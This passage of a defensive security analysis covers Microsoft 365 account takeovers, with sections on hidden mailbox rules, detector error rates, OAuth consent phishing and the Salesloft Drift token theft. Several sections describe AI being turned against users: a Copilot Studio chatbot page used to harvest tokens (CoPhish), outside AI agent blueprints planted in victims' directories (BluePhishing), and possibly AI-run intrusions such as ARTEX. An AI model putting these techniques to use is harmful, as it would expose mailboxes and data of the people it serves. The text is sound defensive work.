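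Microsoft's more precise Attacker in the Middle alert triggers when Microsoft links a login session to a malicious relay server, and it raises the user to high risk. But Microsoft must already have identified the relay, it calculates the result only after the login, and the firm needs one of the more expensive licence bundles. The password spray alert would probably not have helped against Huntress's attacker, because it triggers only when an attacker successfully validates a user's password, and someone replaying a token doesn't submit one.

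According to The Hacker News, the intruder in the Huntress campaign used at least one compromised mailbox to send spam to hundreds of outside recipients before Entra ID Protection rated the account high risk.

### The parts of a malicious mailbox rule

A mailbox rule has a name, conditions that select messages, and an action to perform on them. It may also have a stop-processing flag, which prevents later rules from running on the same message. The mail service stores the rule and applies it as messages arrive, so it keeps working after the intruder logs off.

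*Suspicious Outlook rules* (Dossantos, 2023) lists features that the security company Expel repeatedly saw in the malicious rules it investigated. These features overlap with those of the rules in the two 2026 cases, but the three sets are not identical.

| Part | Reco's intruder | Huntress's attacker | Expel's earlier incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | One to three characters, such as "a", "cc" or "..." | "sss", "iT", "d", or a row of eight dots | Single or repeated characters, or a warning such as "IT – Don't Disable" |
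| Conditions | None, so the rule catches every message | Words such as "payroll", "deposit" and "bonus", or a particular sender; in one mailbox, every message | Words such as "invoice", "password" and "fraud", or single vowels that match nearly everything |
| Action | Delete, delete permanently, or move to Archive | Delete, or mark as read and move to RSS Feeds or Conversation History | Mark as read, delete, or move to RSS, Archive, Conversation History or Deleted Items |
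| Stop-processing flag | On | Not reported | Not listed |

A rule named with a single dot is easy to overlook in a list, and few people open the RSS Feeds folder. The flag matters when the victim also has rules. Ines, for example, might have a rule that copies suppliers' messages to a folder called Suppliers. If an intruder's rule runs first with the flag on, those copies are never made, and she loses the one place where she might still have seen the messages.

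Intruders hide messages that would warn the owner, such as a notice that someone has added a new login method. They also hide replies and bounce messages prompted by email they have sent in the owner's name. If Ines's colleague answers "Did you really send this?", the intruder needs to see the question before Ines does, or keep her from seeing it at all.

In one incident in the Huntress campaign, an attacker used mailbox rules to take over a conversation. The attacker emailed an outside accountant about payroll from a victim's mailbox. The attacker also changed an existing rule to catch any message that mentioned payroll, direct deposit, bank or bonus, and five minutes later added another that hid all mail from the accountant. The victim would still have received ordinary mail. Palmer (2026), in *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts*, reports that the attacker apparently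 received no payment. Microsoft has described a similar aim in a group it calls Storm-2755, which used hijacked sessions at Canadian organisations to learn how their payroll and human resources departments worked.

Narrow rules like the accountant one are harder for a victim to notice than the rule in the Reco case, which hid every message. A buyer who normally gets a hundred messages a day would wonder about an empty inbox by lunchtime. The intruder seems to have accepted that risk because the rule required no knowledge of the victim.

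Mailbox rules can also forward mail, which gives an outsider copies of new messages without further sign-ins. None of the rules in Reco's case forwarded mail. In a separate device-code phishing campaign, Microsoft found rules that redirected messages as well as rules that hid them.

### Which audit events record a rule

Exchange writes a New-InboxRule audit event when someone creates a mailbox rule and a Set-InboxRule event when someone changes one. Dossantos describes a detector that reads both events and extracts the rule's settings, the source address and the user's identity.

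A firm that searches only for the first two events could find no trace in its logs of a rule that is visible in the victim's settings. According to ThreatRoundup, a rule made in Outlook on the web may appear only as an event called UpdateInboxRules, with the details in a field called OperationProperties. An intruder with a stolen browser session is quite likely to use Outlook on the web. To find out which events it needs to collect, a firm can create a test rule in each mail program its employees use and look for it in the log.

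Changes to existing mailbox rules need as much attention as new rules. The attacker in the Huntress case modified a rule before the payroll fraud, and a detector that checks only new rules would have missed that step.

### How detectors tell malicious rules from ordinary ones

Microsoft has two risk detections for mailbox rules. "Suspicious inbox manipulation rules" flags suspicious rules that delete or move messages or folders. "Suspicious inbox forwarding" flags suspicious forwarding, such as a rule that sends a copy of every email to an outside address. Both use information from Defender for Cloud Apps. Microsoft doesn't publish the exact criteria or an error rate for either.

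Microsoft calculates both detections afterwards, so they can take up to 48 hours to appear, as its travel alerts can. The intruder Reco described usually had the rule in place within 15 minutes of signing in and could finish the rest the same day. An alert would still help a firm find the rule and clean up, but would often come too late to prevent the fraud. Firms without the required licences don't get either detection in full.

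Dossantos warns that alerting on every rule change would flood analysts with false positives, because people routinely create rules to delete spam, sort mail into folders or mark messages as read. One odd setting isn't enough to justify an alert either, so Expel gives more weight to combinations, such as a one-character name together with the word "invoice" and a move to the RSS folder. Its analysts record whether each alert was real, and the company uses those decisions to adjust the detector. This should improve precision over time, but it does less for coverage because analysts review only the rules that the detector has already flagged.

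Reco's pattern is stricter and matches only mailbox rules with a name of one to three characters, no conditions, the stop-processing flag, and an action that deletes messages or moves them to Archive.

That pattern does poorly in a rough test against rules from the Huntress campaign, which Reco didn't use to write it. It would miss the payroll and accountant rules because they had conditions. It would also miss the rules that moved mail to RSS Feeds or Conversation History, and the rule named with eight dots. It might match the rule that marked all incoming mail as read and deleted it, if the rule's name was short and the flag was on. Among Expel's older examples, it would miss a rule that lists single vowels because that counts as a condition, even though the rule catches almost as much mail as one with no conditions.

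A looser pattern would catch more of these rules, but also more innocent ones. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a rule moves mail out of the inbox and has either a very short name or a financial keyword. Ines, who handles invoices, might have a rule called "inv" that moves paid invoices to Archive. It would meet both the name and keyword tests and trigger an alert every time she edited it.

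### How much Reco's test proves

Reco tested its pattern on 501 rule changes made in 46 organisations over 30 days. The pattern matched all eight attacker rules and none of the other 493. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate from this test deserve different amounts of trust.

The eight matches provide almost no evidence of the pattern's coverage, because the pattern describes those same eight rules and was bound to match them. Even in a fresh test, matching eight out of eight would be compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 69%. The rules also came from one intruder at one organisation, so they are closer to a single observation than to eight.

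The absence of false alarms is more informative, because ordinary users made the other 493 changes without any connection to the pattern. It still doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 493 harmless changes is

(1 − p)⁴⁹³

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Reco's result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 60 false alarms per 10,000 changes. The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, but colleagues often follow the same instructions for setting up their mail. The sample may therefore amount to fewer than 493 independent tests, and the real limit could be higher.

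Even the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 0.6% would be manageable at most firms. Reco's organisations averaged about 11 harmless rule changes a month, so each would have a false alert about every 15 months. A security company that watched 1,000 of them would have about 64 a month, or two a day. Travel alerts are so much harder to manage because people sign in far more often than they edit mailbox rules.

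Precision would still depend on the number of intruders. If attackers created ten matching rules a month across the security company's 1,000 customers, and the false-alarm rate was at the pessimistic limit, about 14% of the company's alerts would be real. That would be a good result for an alert that takes an analyst a minute to check. The analyst can read the rule, look at the sign-in that preceded it, and call the mailbox owner, since an email might go straight into the hidden folder.

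### Rules made by assistants

Mail assistants and plug-ins could change these numbers. An assistant asked to keep newsletters out of the inbox might create a rule to do it, and one tidying up an old mailbox might add dozens of rules to the log within a few minutes. Reco's 493 harmless changes are of little use for estimating false alarms from such assistants unless similar assistants made some of those changes.

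The pattern's requirement for a very short name would probably prevent most of these alerts, because a language model asked to organise mail tends to choose names like "Newsletters". Expel's features could trigger more of them. A buyer might reasonably ask an agent to "Move anything with 'invoice' in the subject to Archive and mark it as read", and the resulting rule would combine a suspicious keyword, two suspicious actions and a suspicious folder. A request to archive everything during a holiday would produce a rule with no conditions.

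An agent needs the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission to create a mailbox rule through Microsoft Graph, and permission to read mail doesn't include it. Deskhand has only Mail.Read, so neither Deskhand nor someone who stole its tokens could hide Ines's mail with a rule. Consent phishers also request access to mailbox settings, so an application that asks for this permission deserves a closer look even if its purpose sounds harmless.

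The consent record can therefore help an analyst rule out suspects. If a strange rule appears in Ines's mailbox and no approved application has permission to create rules, the rule came from her own session, which could have been used by a thief, Ines herself, or an agent working in her browser. The permissions can't distinguish between these, so the session identifier and the preceding sign-ins are more useful for telling them apart.

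An agent can also hide mail without creating a rule. With Mail.ReadWrite, which allows changes to messages, it could check the inbox every few seconds and move each unwanted message as it arrived. The mailbox would look much the same to Ines, but these detectors would have no rule to examine. An analyst would have to look for the individual moves and deletions. Unlike a rule, this method stops working when the agent loses its access.

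Deskhand could make a hidden rule easier to discover. Mail.Read isn't limited to the inbox, so if Deskhand's morning summary covered every folder, it would include a supplier's message that an intruder's rule had moved to RSS Feeds. A summary of only the inbox would miss the message, as Ines did. If the rule had permanently deleted the message, neither Deskhand nor Ines would see it.

### Whether an AI agent ran Reco's intrusion

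The speed and uniformity of the eight takeovers led Reco to ask whether an AI agent did the work after each login. Besides the 48-second rule, one account produced 355 SharePoint sharing events in under three minutes, and another sent nine emails in four minutes. Reco has moderate confidence that the intruder used a script and low confidence that an AI agent directed the work. It notes that ordinary phishing kits and scripts also fit the evidence.

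Two sharing events a second is strong evidence that nobody was clicking through menus, although one click on a large folder might produce many events. A person could easily send nine emails in four minutes, especially with the text prepared in advance. Even when the pace suggests software, it doesn't show what type, since a short script can create a mailbox rule in less than a second without a language model.

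The same point can be put in terms of odds:

odds of an agent after seeing the speed = odds before × (chance of this speed with an agent ÷ chance of this speed with a script)

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of one to nine that an agent rather than a script ran the intrusion. If agents and scripts would each create a mailbox rule this quickly 90% of the time, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at one to nine. To change the odds, the analyst needs evidence that is more likely with one than with the other.

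Automated tools that work this quickly are already sold. Coralogix's *Evil Token* describes a phishing campaign in which automated tools used stolen tokens to list a victim's email, copy data, create inbox rules and send more phishing messages, often within minutes of the compromise. The uniformity Reco noticed also fits a script at least as well as an agent, since a script repeats the same steps by design.

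There was better evidence of AI in a different 2026 intrusion. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of software to IT service companies, to a group called Storm-0940 that used an AI agent framework named ARTEX. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress found its own data consistent with that conclusion and described scripted tools with an operator steering them. Even this intrusion wasn't the work of only a person, a script or an agent, because all three had a role.

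Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* lists signs that defenders can look for, including more than 270 commands in an hour, odd strings containing "zz", and leaked identifiers that it calls intent IDs. The strings and identifiers are more useful than the pace because there would be no reason for an ordinary script to contain them. The pace was about one command every 13 seconds, much slower than the sharing events in Reco's case. Commands and sharing events are different units, but an analyst who compared the two intrusions by speed alone would have judged Reco's more likely to involve AI, when the ARTEX intrusion is the more likely of the two.

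Mailbox logs contain less of this kind of evidence than commands typed on a computer, which can include comments, file names and leftover identifiers. A rule named "a" with no conditions has almost no text in which an agent could leave a trace. An intruder's reaction to an obstacle might reveal more. If one method of hiding mail failed and the next attempt addressed the specific error, that would suggest a person or an agent rather than a simple script, though it would not show which.

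### Why the intruder could still read mail after the shutdown

On one of Reco's accounts, an intruder read mail 20 seconds after the organisation had disabled the account and revoked its refresh tokens. Disabling an account prevents new logins, and revoking refresh tokens prevents them from being used to get new access tokens, but an access token that Microsoft has already issued remains valid until it expires, about an hour after issue. The mail service can check the token's signature and expiry time without checking the account's status in Entra.

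Suppose an intruder gets an access token for Ines's mailbox at 10:00 and Tomas disables her account at 10:10. The intruder could keep reading her mail until about 11:00. A program could copy a large mailbox in that time, so the token's remaining life may matter more than the few minutes Tomas saved by acting quickly.

Microsoft's remedy is Continuous Access Evaluation. Entra notifies services such as Exchange of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account or revoking its tokens, and the service then refuses access tokens that would otherwise still be valid. Both the service and the program using the token must support it, and the notice takes some time to arrive. Mail access after 20 seconds could mean that the intruder's program lacked support or that the notice had not yet arrived. The 20-second figure may also be imprecise if it came from Exchange's mail-access event,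 which can combine two minutes of activity in one record.

Revoking the tokens doesn't remove what the intruder left behind. The mailbox rule keeps hiding messages, the fake computer stays in the directory, and the added authenticator app can still approve logins once the account is active again. According to Palmer, Huntress advises revoking the sessions, resetting the password, checking the registered devices and login methods, and reviewing the inbox rules. The order matters because if Tomas restored Ines's account before removing the intruder's authenticator, the intruder might be able to use it to get back in.

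Huntress also recommends requiring a second login step for every user, application and type of client. This closes gaps that let someone sign in with a password alone, but it wouldn't have stopped the relay pages, because victims completed the second step themselves. ThreatRoundup recommends passkeys or hardware security keys, which a fake page can't relay because they work only with the genuine site. It also recommends requiring people to connect from devices the firm manages. Passkeys don't help if a thief copies a token from a computer that is already logged in.

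Revoking all of Ines's tokens would also disconnect Deskhand, so she would have to sign in to it again. That is a minor inconvenience, and it gives Tomas a good opportunity to check which applications have access to her mailbox. Huntress's checklist, as Palmer reports it, doesn't include this check. If an intruder had approved an application from Ines's session, the application would lose its current tokens, but its consent would remain in the directory until someone removed it.

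## ChatGPT asks to read a mailbox: telling a wanted app from a malicious one

An application can gain access to a mailbox because an intruder approved it from a stolen session, because an employee was tricked into approving it, or because an employee wanted the product. The log entries for all three can look alike. Graeber, a researcher at Red Canary, worked through a case in which a non-administrator had approved the real ChatGPT. Graeber staged the case with a test account, but the investigation followed much the same steps as Red Canary's investigation of a real incident.

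### What the two log entries recorded

At 20:22:16 UTC on 2 December 2025, the test user let ChatGPT read a Microsoft 365 mailbox. Entra logged "Add service principal" and, about a tenth of a second later, "Consent to application". The two entries share a correlation ID, which shows that this approval added ChatGPT to the organisation.

Both entries list the user's account name and unique directory ID. The display name beside them is "Azure ESTS Service", Microsoft's login service, so an analyst who read only that field might think a Microsoft process had acted alone.

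The consent entry lists four scopes. Deskhand also requested two of them, Mail.Read and offline_access. The other two, openid and profile, let an application learn who the user is. Three fields in the entry are "False", which means the user consented without an administrator's authority, the permissions are delegated, and they cover only this mailbox. Another field shows the user's permissions for the application before and after the event, separated by an arrow. The part before the arrow is empty, so the user had not approved anything for ChatGPT earlier.

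Both entries record the IP address from which the user clicked "Accept", not the address of a ChatGPT server. The field that would normally name the browser contains "EvoSTS", which according to Graeber means that someone used the ordinary consent prompt. An analyst has to check the sign-in log to identify the browser or device.

Whoever registers an application chooses its display name, so the name "ChatGPT" is weak evidence. The application's identifier is much better evidence because it is unique worldwide. The entries also include the identifier of the organisation that owns the application. Graeber found that it matched neither the test organisation's own identifier nor the two that Microsoft uses for its own applications, so the application came from an outside company.

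The "Add service principal" entry also lists eight reply addresses, where Microsoft may send the one-time code after an approval. Seven are at chatgpt.com, openai.com or openai.org. The eighth, "localhost", refers to the user's own computer and is a common leftover from software testing. An unfamiliar domain would be more worrying, since its owner could receive the code.

### Why the approval looked suspicious and turned out to be harmless

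Attackers often abuse Mail.Read, and offline_access would let them keep that access. An ordinary user had added the application without review. A fake application named ChatGPT would have produced the same two entries with the same layout. Graeber judged the case benign because the application really was OpenAI's.

That settles only one of the four questions Graeber recommends asking. The others are whether the user meant to connect the application, whether it is allowed to read this user's mail, and whether the organisation has approved it. The two log entries don't show any of this. In the test, the researchers controlled the account and knew what its user intended, but at Ines's firm, Tomas would have to call her to find out.

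The right application identifier doesn't rule out an attack. An intruder using Ines's stolen session could connect her mailbox to the intruder's own ChatGPT account. Entra would record OpenAI's real identifier, because the application is real, and the entries have no field showing which ChatGPT account was connected. The most useful clues would then be the IP address and the sign-in that came before the connection.

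A firm also has to decide what it wants to detect. Graeber distinguishes malicious applications from unsanctioned ones, meaning those the firm hasn't approved. If Ines connects ChatGPT because she likes it, the alert is a false positive for a team looking for attackers but correct for a team that enforces rules on where company mail may go. The detector's precision would therefore differ between the two teams.

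### Red Canary's rule, condition by condition

The rule raises an alert when a non-administrator grants a new outside application at least one commonly abused permission. Graeber offers it as a starting point that keeps the number of alerts low, but does not give an error rate. An event must meet all five of the rule's conditions.

**New consent.** The "before" part of the permissions field must be empty, so the rule doesn't alert on changes to consent that a user has already given. The rule therefore misses an application that Ines approved for signing in last spring and that now gets access to her mail. The check depends on a text format that Microsoft doesn't document, so a change to the format could disable the rule without anyone noticing. The check is redundant unless a firm drops the requirement that the application be new to the organisation, because nobody can have already given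 permissions to a service principal that didn't exist.

**Risky scope.** The consent must include at least one of 24 permissions:

| Data | Scopes on the list |
|---|---|
| Mail | Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.ReadBasic, Mail.Read.Shared, Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, Mail.ReadBasic.Shared |
| Mailbox contents and settings | MailboxItem.Read, MailboxFolder.Read, MailboxFolder.ReadWrite, MailboxSettings.Read, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |
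| Calendars | Calendars.Read, Calendars.ReadWrite, Calendars.ReadBasic, Calendars.Read.Shared, Calendars.ReadWrite.Shared |
| Chats and meetings | Chat.Read, Chat.ReadWrite, OnlineMeetings.Read, OnlineMeetings.ReadWrite |
| Files and sites | Files.Read.All, Files.ReadWrite.All, Sites.Read.All, Sites.ReadWrite.All |

This removes alerts for the many websites where employees use their work account only to log in. But the list doesn't include Mail.Send, which lets an application send mail as the user, or Notes.ReadWrite, which gives access to the user's OneNote notebooks. It also leaves out permissions for contacts and for older mail protocols such as IMAP, which let a program download a whole mailbox. The list should catch most consent phishers, since most of them want mail, but a firm could easily add these permissions.

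**Non-administrator.** The rule ignores approvals by administrators, such as Tomas's approval of Deskhand. Graeber assumes that attackers are more likely to target ordinary users, who are also less likely to recognise a suspicious request. But the rule misses the most damaging mistakes, because an administrator can approve more permissions and approve them for everyone. At most firms, administrators give consent so rarely that a colleague could review each case by hand.

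**New application.** The two log entries must have the same correlation number. If 400 of Ines's colleagues connected ChatGPT one by one, the rule would raise only one alert, and the same would happen if they all approved the same malicious application. An analyst who receives the alert therefore needs to check later who has approved the application besides the user it names.

**Outside publisher.** The application must not belong to the organisation or to Microsoft. Graeber says this condition drastically reduces the number of alerts, but attackers have used both kinds of excluded application. DeJesus's *Microsoft Entra ID OAuth Phishing and Detections* describes a campaign against non-governmental organisations in which attackers abused trusted Microsoft applications. The security company Volexity attributed the campaign to a Russian group it calls UTA0352.

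The real ChatGPT and a malicious copy would both meet all five conditions, so the rule only flags approvals for a person to judge. Suppose employees at Ines's firm approve 30 new outside applications a year that request scopes on the list, and one is malicious. The rule's precision would be about 3%, as poor as that of many travel alerts, but Tomas would have only 30 alerts to check that year.

### What Microsoft's default consent policy now blocks

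Microsoft's default policy bars employees from approving the same 24 scopes. At a firm with that policy, a non-administrator normally can't approve any of them for an outside application, so the rule should not fire. An alert there would suggest that someone had loosened the policy.

Microsoft had planned to finish blocking the mail permissions shortly before the test. Presumably the test organisation used a different policy or received the change late. According to the Microsoft text that Graeber quotes, users could still approve access to their own mailboxes by default.

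Microsoft has tightened the default in three rounds:

| When | What now needs an administrator's consent |
|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | Four permissions for files and sites |
| Late October to November 2025 | 20 permissions for mail, calendars, chats and meetings, as well as access through older mail protocols |
| June to July 2026 | Eight permissions for contacts, people and tasks |

Microsoft's notice (2026) covers permissions to change a user's contacts and to read contacts others have shared. It doesn't include Contacts.Read, the permission to read the user's own contacts. Mail.Send and Notes.ReadWrite aren't in any of the three rounds either.

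None of these changes affected consent that users had already given. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), a notice to administrators, stated that existing users of an application could continue using it without interruption. A malicious application that Ines approved in September 2025 could therefore still be reading her mail, and a rule that alerts on new consent would not find it. To find old approvals, Tomas would have to list and review the permissions in the directory.

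The same notice advises firms to set up a process for employees to request an administrator's approval. Without one, employees who want ChatGPT cannot get past the consent screen. Some might then use an agent in their own browser, which bypasses consent.

In August 2026, the exemption for popular mail programs covered six programs, and ChatGPT was not one of them. The policy matches programs by identifier, so an attacker could not get the exemption by naming an application "Thunderbird". That month, Microsoft replaced the six identifiers in its documentation with values such as 00001111-aaaa-2222-bbbb-3333cccc4444. These look like placeholders, and an administrator who copied them into a policy would probably not exempt any program. Firms can switch the exemption off, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*.

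A firm that doesn't want Microsoft's default has two other standard choices. It can forbid user consent altogether, which is the safest setting but sends every request to an administrator. Or it can let employees approve permissions the firm has classified as low impact, if Microsoft has verified the application's publisher or the firm registered the application itself.

It can also write its own policy, for example to let the purchasing department connect ChatGPT. Microsoft evaluates each policy separately, and a user needs only one of them to allow the request. So if Tomas wrote a permissive policy for Ines's department, the exclusions in the default policy would not limit it.

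Entra has another check, on by default, that treats a fake ChatGPT differently from the real one. Microsoft's *Configure risk-based step-up consent using PowerShell* describes a request as risky if the application is newly registered, open to other organisations and from an unverified publisher, and asks for more than basic permissions. Entra then requires an administrator's approval, even where employees could otherwise consent. This would probably stop a recently registered imitation, unless the administrator mistook it for the real product.

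### CoPhish: a consent request behind a Microsoft address

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated a lure that begins on a real Microsoft website. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, can publish a demonstration page for each bot at a Microsoft web address. The page looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot assistant and has a "Login" button, which an attacker who builds a bot can link to a consent request for the attacker's application. If the visitor accepts, the bot receives an access token and sends it to the attacker. The visitor can then chat with the bot as if nothing had happened.

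Checking the web address doesn't help, because both the chatbot page and the consent prompt belong to Microsoft. The firm's web traffic logs don't show a connection to the attacker either, because the bot sends the token from Microsoft's servers, not from the visitor's computer.

Entra still records "Consent to application" with the attacker's application and the scopes, as it would after any other lure. Copilot Studio also logs the creation of a bot and changes to its login step, and Datadog Security Labs recommends monitoring both. The Copilot Studio events help only if the attacker built the bot inside the victim's organisation, because otherwise they are in a log that the victim can't read.

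By October 2025, Microsoft's restrictions still left two groups exposed. The first was ordinary employees at a firm where an intruder already had an account. By default, any employee can register an application in the firm's directory, so the intruder could register one and ask colleagues to approve it. In the demonstration, the application could read and send mail and edit OneNote notebooks. Red Canary's rule would miss it because the firm itself is the publisher.

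The November 2025 change would block that request because it included reading mail. Datadog Security Labs expected the OneNote permission to be the only one employees could still grant. But Microsoft's published list doesn't exclude Mail.Send either, so an employee could apparently still let an application send mail. A firm can prevent this by forbidding user consent, and it can make the attack harder by stopping ordinary employees from registering applications.

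People with an application administrator's role were exposed too, because the policies for ordinary users don't limit them. They can approve any delegated permission for any application, including one from an attacker's organisation. A tighter user policy wouldn't have protected Tomas, and Red Canary's rule wouldn't have flagged his mistake. Microsoft doesn't let this role approve application-only permissions for Microsoft Graph, so the attacker could act as Tomas but couldn't use his approval to open every mailbox in the firm. Giving the role to fewer people and alerting on every consent they give would help more here than changing the default again.

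### BluePhishing: consent that lets an outsider create agents

A year later, Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) applied the same deception to Microsoft's agent identities. It argues that Microsoft modelled these identities closely on ordinary applications, so they can be abused in many of the same ways. *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the research, reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. The researchers warned Microsoft before publishing.

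The attacker prepares a blueprint, the template for agent identities, in their own organisation. The victim receives a link to a genuine Microsoft consent page for what appears to be an outside company's AI agent. As with ordinary applications, an administrator can consent for the whole organisation, but an employee can grant only access that they have themselves.

Accepting an ordinary application adds one service principal, which can use only the permissions that someone approved. Accepting an agent adds a record of its blueprint to the victim's directory, and Microsoft automatically gives that record the right to create up to 250 agent identities there. The attacker holds the blueprint's secret and can use it to create agents inside the victim's organisation and get tokens for them.

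These agents don't automatically have access to anyone's mail. They can inherit permissions that the blueprint's owner requested in advance. In the experiment, they read information about users and groups. An agent with few permissions is of limited use for theft, but it lets an attacker keep a lasting presence under a name that may look like part of the firm's own AI project.

Microsoft records in Entra's audit log every agent identity that is created and how it was created. A firm that has never bought an agent from an outside company should find no entries for outside blueprints, so even one would justify an investigation. A firm with hundreds of legitimate agents would have to know which blueprints it uses and look for entries from any others.

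Red Canary's rule seems poorly suited to this attack. Its 24 scopes don't include permission to read information about users and groups, so a consent like the one in the experiment wouldn't trigger it. The right to create agents wouldn't trigger it either, because the attacker doesn't request that right and Entra adds it after the approval. For the same reason, a consent policy that assesses only the requested permissions could let through a blueprint that requests very little.

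Microsoft says consent policies apply to outside agents. If Ines's firm forbids user consent, she can't add one, and the attacker has to persuade an administrator instead. But Antipov also mentions that Microsoft told administrators it would let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026. Creating one had required a special role. An intruder with an ordinary employee's account might then be able to build a malicious blueprint inside the firm, much as the intruder in the CoPhish scenario registers an internal application.

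Cleaning up after a malicious blueprint takes more work than with an ordinary application. For a malicious application, Graeber recommends deleting the consent and then the service principal. But deleting the consent to a blueprint doesn't remove its right to create agents, and no administrator can revoke that right, so Tomas would have to disable the blueprint's record or remove it from the directory.

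He would also need to find the agents it had already created. Semperis, an identity security company, notes that every agent identity has a required field containing its blueprint's identifier, so a search for that identifier would find them all. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) recommends reviewing agents from outside blueprints together with their permissions. That review could miss some permissions, because in the BluePhishing tests neither Entra nor Microsoft Graph displayed the delegated permissions that agents had inherited. Tomas could look up one of these agents, see no worrying permissions, and leave it in place with access he didn't know about.

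## The Salesloft Drift theft: tokens taken from a chat assistant's vendor

Even when a company approves a genuine application, the vendor holds the application's tokens. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company whose products include Drift, an AI chat assistant. Companies put Drift on their websites so visitors could contact them, and connected it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many firms keep sales records and support requests. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

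### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft traced the intrusion to its account on GitHub, a site where companies store source code. According to the company's findings, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker used the account between March and June 2025 to download code, add a guest user and explore the Salesloft and Drift systems. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' applications. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* notes that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Salesloft says it has since removed personal access tokens and other ways to reach its source code without using its central login.

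All of that took place in Salesloft's systems, where customers had no logs to read. They could see only what followed, when the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, dates this activity from at least 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies, including records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Google believes these were the main aim. Support cases are a likely place to find them because people asking for help sometimes paste in a key or a log file.

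On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. These tokens worked only on mailboxes connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read others at the same company. The Salesforce tokens were more damaging because a single token could open all of a company's support cases.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift, for any service, as potentially stolen.

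CyberScoop includes Okta in the figure of 700, although the attacker's attempts there failed, so the figure is not a count of organisations that lost data. By the time of CyberScoop's article, nearly 40 companies had publicly said the campaign had affected them, and more than 20 of those were security vendors.

### What one customer's logs contained

Cloudflare (2025), which protects websites and speeds them up, published a timeline, accurate to the second, of the attack on its Salesforce data. The attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August and exported the support cases on the morning of 17 August.

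| Signal in Cloudflare's logs | First seen (UTC) | Time before the bulk export |
|---|---|---|
| Login from an AWS address | 12 August, 22:14 | 4 days 13 hours |
| Request for a list of every type of record | 12 August, 22:14 | 4 days 13 hours |
| Broad query on support cases | 13 August, 19:33 | 3 days 16 hours |
| Counts of all accounts, contacts and users | 14 August, 00:17 | 3 days 11 hours |
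| Login from a second hosting company | 17 August, 11:11 | 33 seconds |
| Deletion of the export job | 17 August, 11:15 | None; nearly 4 minutes after the export began |

Google published 20 source addresses from the attack. Eighteen belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by relaying it through other people's computers. A sales integration has no obvious reason to use Tor, so a firm could alert on any Tor connection without first learning what was normal. That rule would have missed the attack on Cloudflare, which came from the other two addresses, one at AWS and one at the hosting company DigitalOcean. Drift itself ran on AWS, which made the AWS address less conspicuous. A firm that had exempted all AWS addresses would have noticed nothing until the attacker switched to DigitalOcean, half a minute before the export.

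Software usually sends a client name with each request. Google listed four client names from the campaign and labelled two of them malicious. One, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", is a useful search term because ordinary software is unlikely to use it. The other resembles the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool. The remaining two belong to common Python libraries, so searching for them would also find harmless scripts. All four names are weak evidence in the long run because an attacker can change them or copy the name Drift uses.

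**Query volume and content.** The content of the attacker's early queries was a better signal than their volume. A chat assistant might look up one visitor's company many times a day, but it would have little reason to count every account and user. Most of the early queries were small. One asked for only 20 users, and others returned a single number. The attacker also looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare thinks helped the attacker stay below them. A detector that measured only volume might have reacted to the broad query of 13 August, which returned one of the larger early responses. The export itself would have been much easier to detect, but it took three minutes and 22 seconds, too little time for an analyst to open an alert and stop it.

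The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. This removed the main evidence from where an administrator would normally look, but Cloudflare rebuilt the events from other logs. Google also found that deleting jobs had not affected the logs. If an integration has never deleted a job before, the deletion is suspicious in itself, although by then the attacker already has the data.

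On 9 August, someone at the same AWS address tested a Cloudflare customer's access key against Cloudflare's own service, but the key was invalid. The address appeared in Cloudflare's Salesforce logs three days later. Failed key checks are presumably common at a company of that size, so this one became meaningful only when an investigator could compare the two sets of logs.

### Who noticed, and when

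Cloudflare began responding when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export. The evidence had been in the logs since 12 August. Salesloft had cut Drift's connections and posted a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that either concerned its own data.

Salesforce first alerted Zscaler, another security company, a week after the theft had ended, saying that unauthorised addresses were using Zscaler's Drift token. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but had left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. An unused integration is the easiest kind to monitor because it should have almost no normal activity, so almost any request is worth checking. Revoking the token on the day the firm stops using the product is easier than monitoring it.

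Elastic received no notification, but after the public disclosure it checked its systems and found that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox. Its Salesforce data was unaffected. Okta searched its logs after hearing the news and found failed attempts to use a Drift token. It later matched the attempts to the addresses and client names that Google had published.

Salesforce was better placed than any of these customers to notice the campaign early. Each customer could see an unfamiliar address using one token, while Salesforce could see the same address using many companies' tokens. Drift's real servers did the same, so that pattern alone would not have been enough to identify the attacker, but the attacker's addresses were new.

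### Why login alerts didn't help

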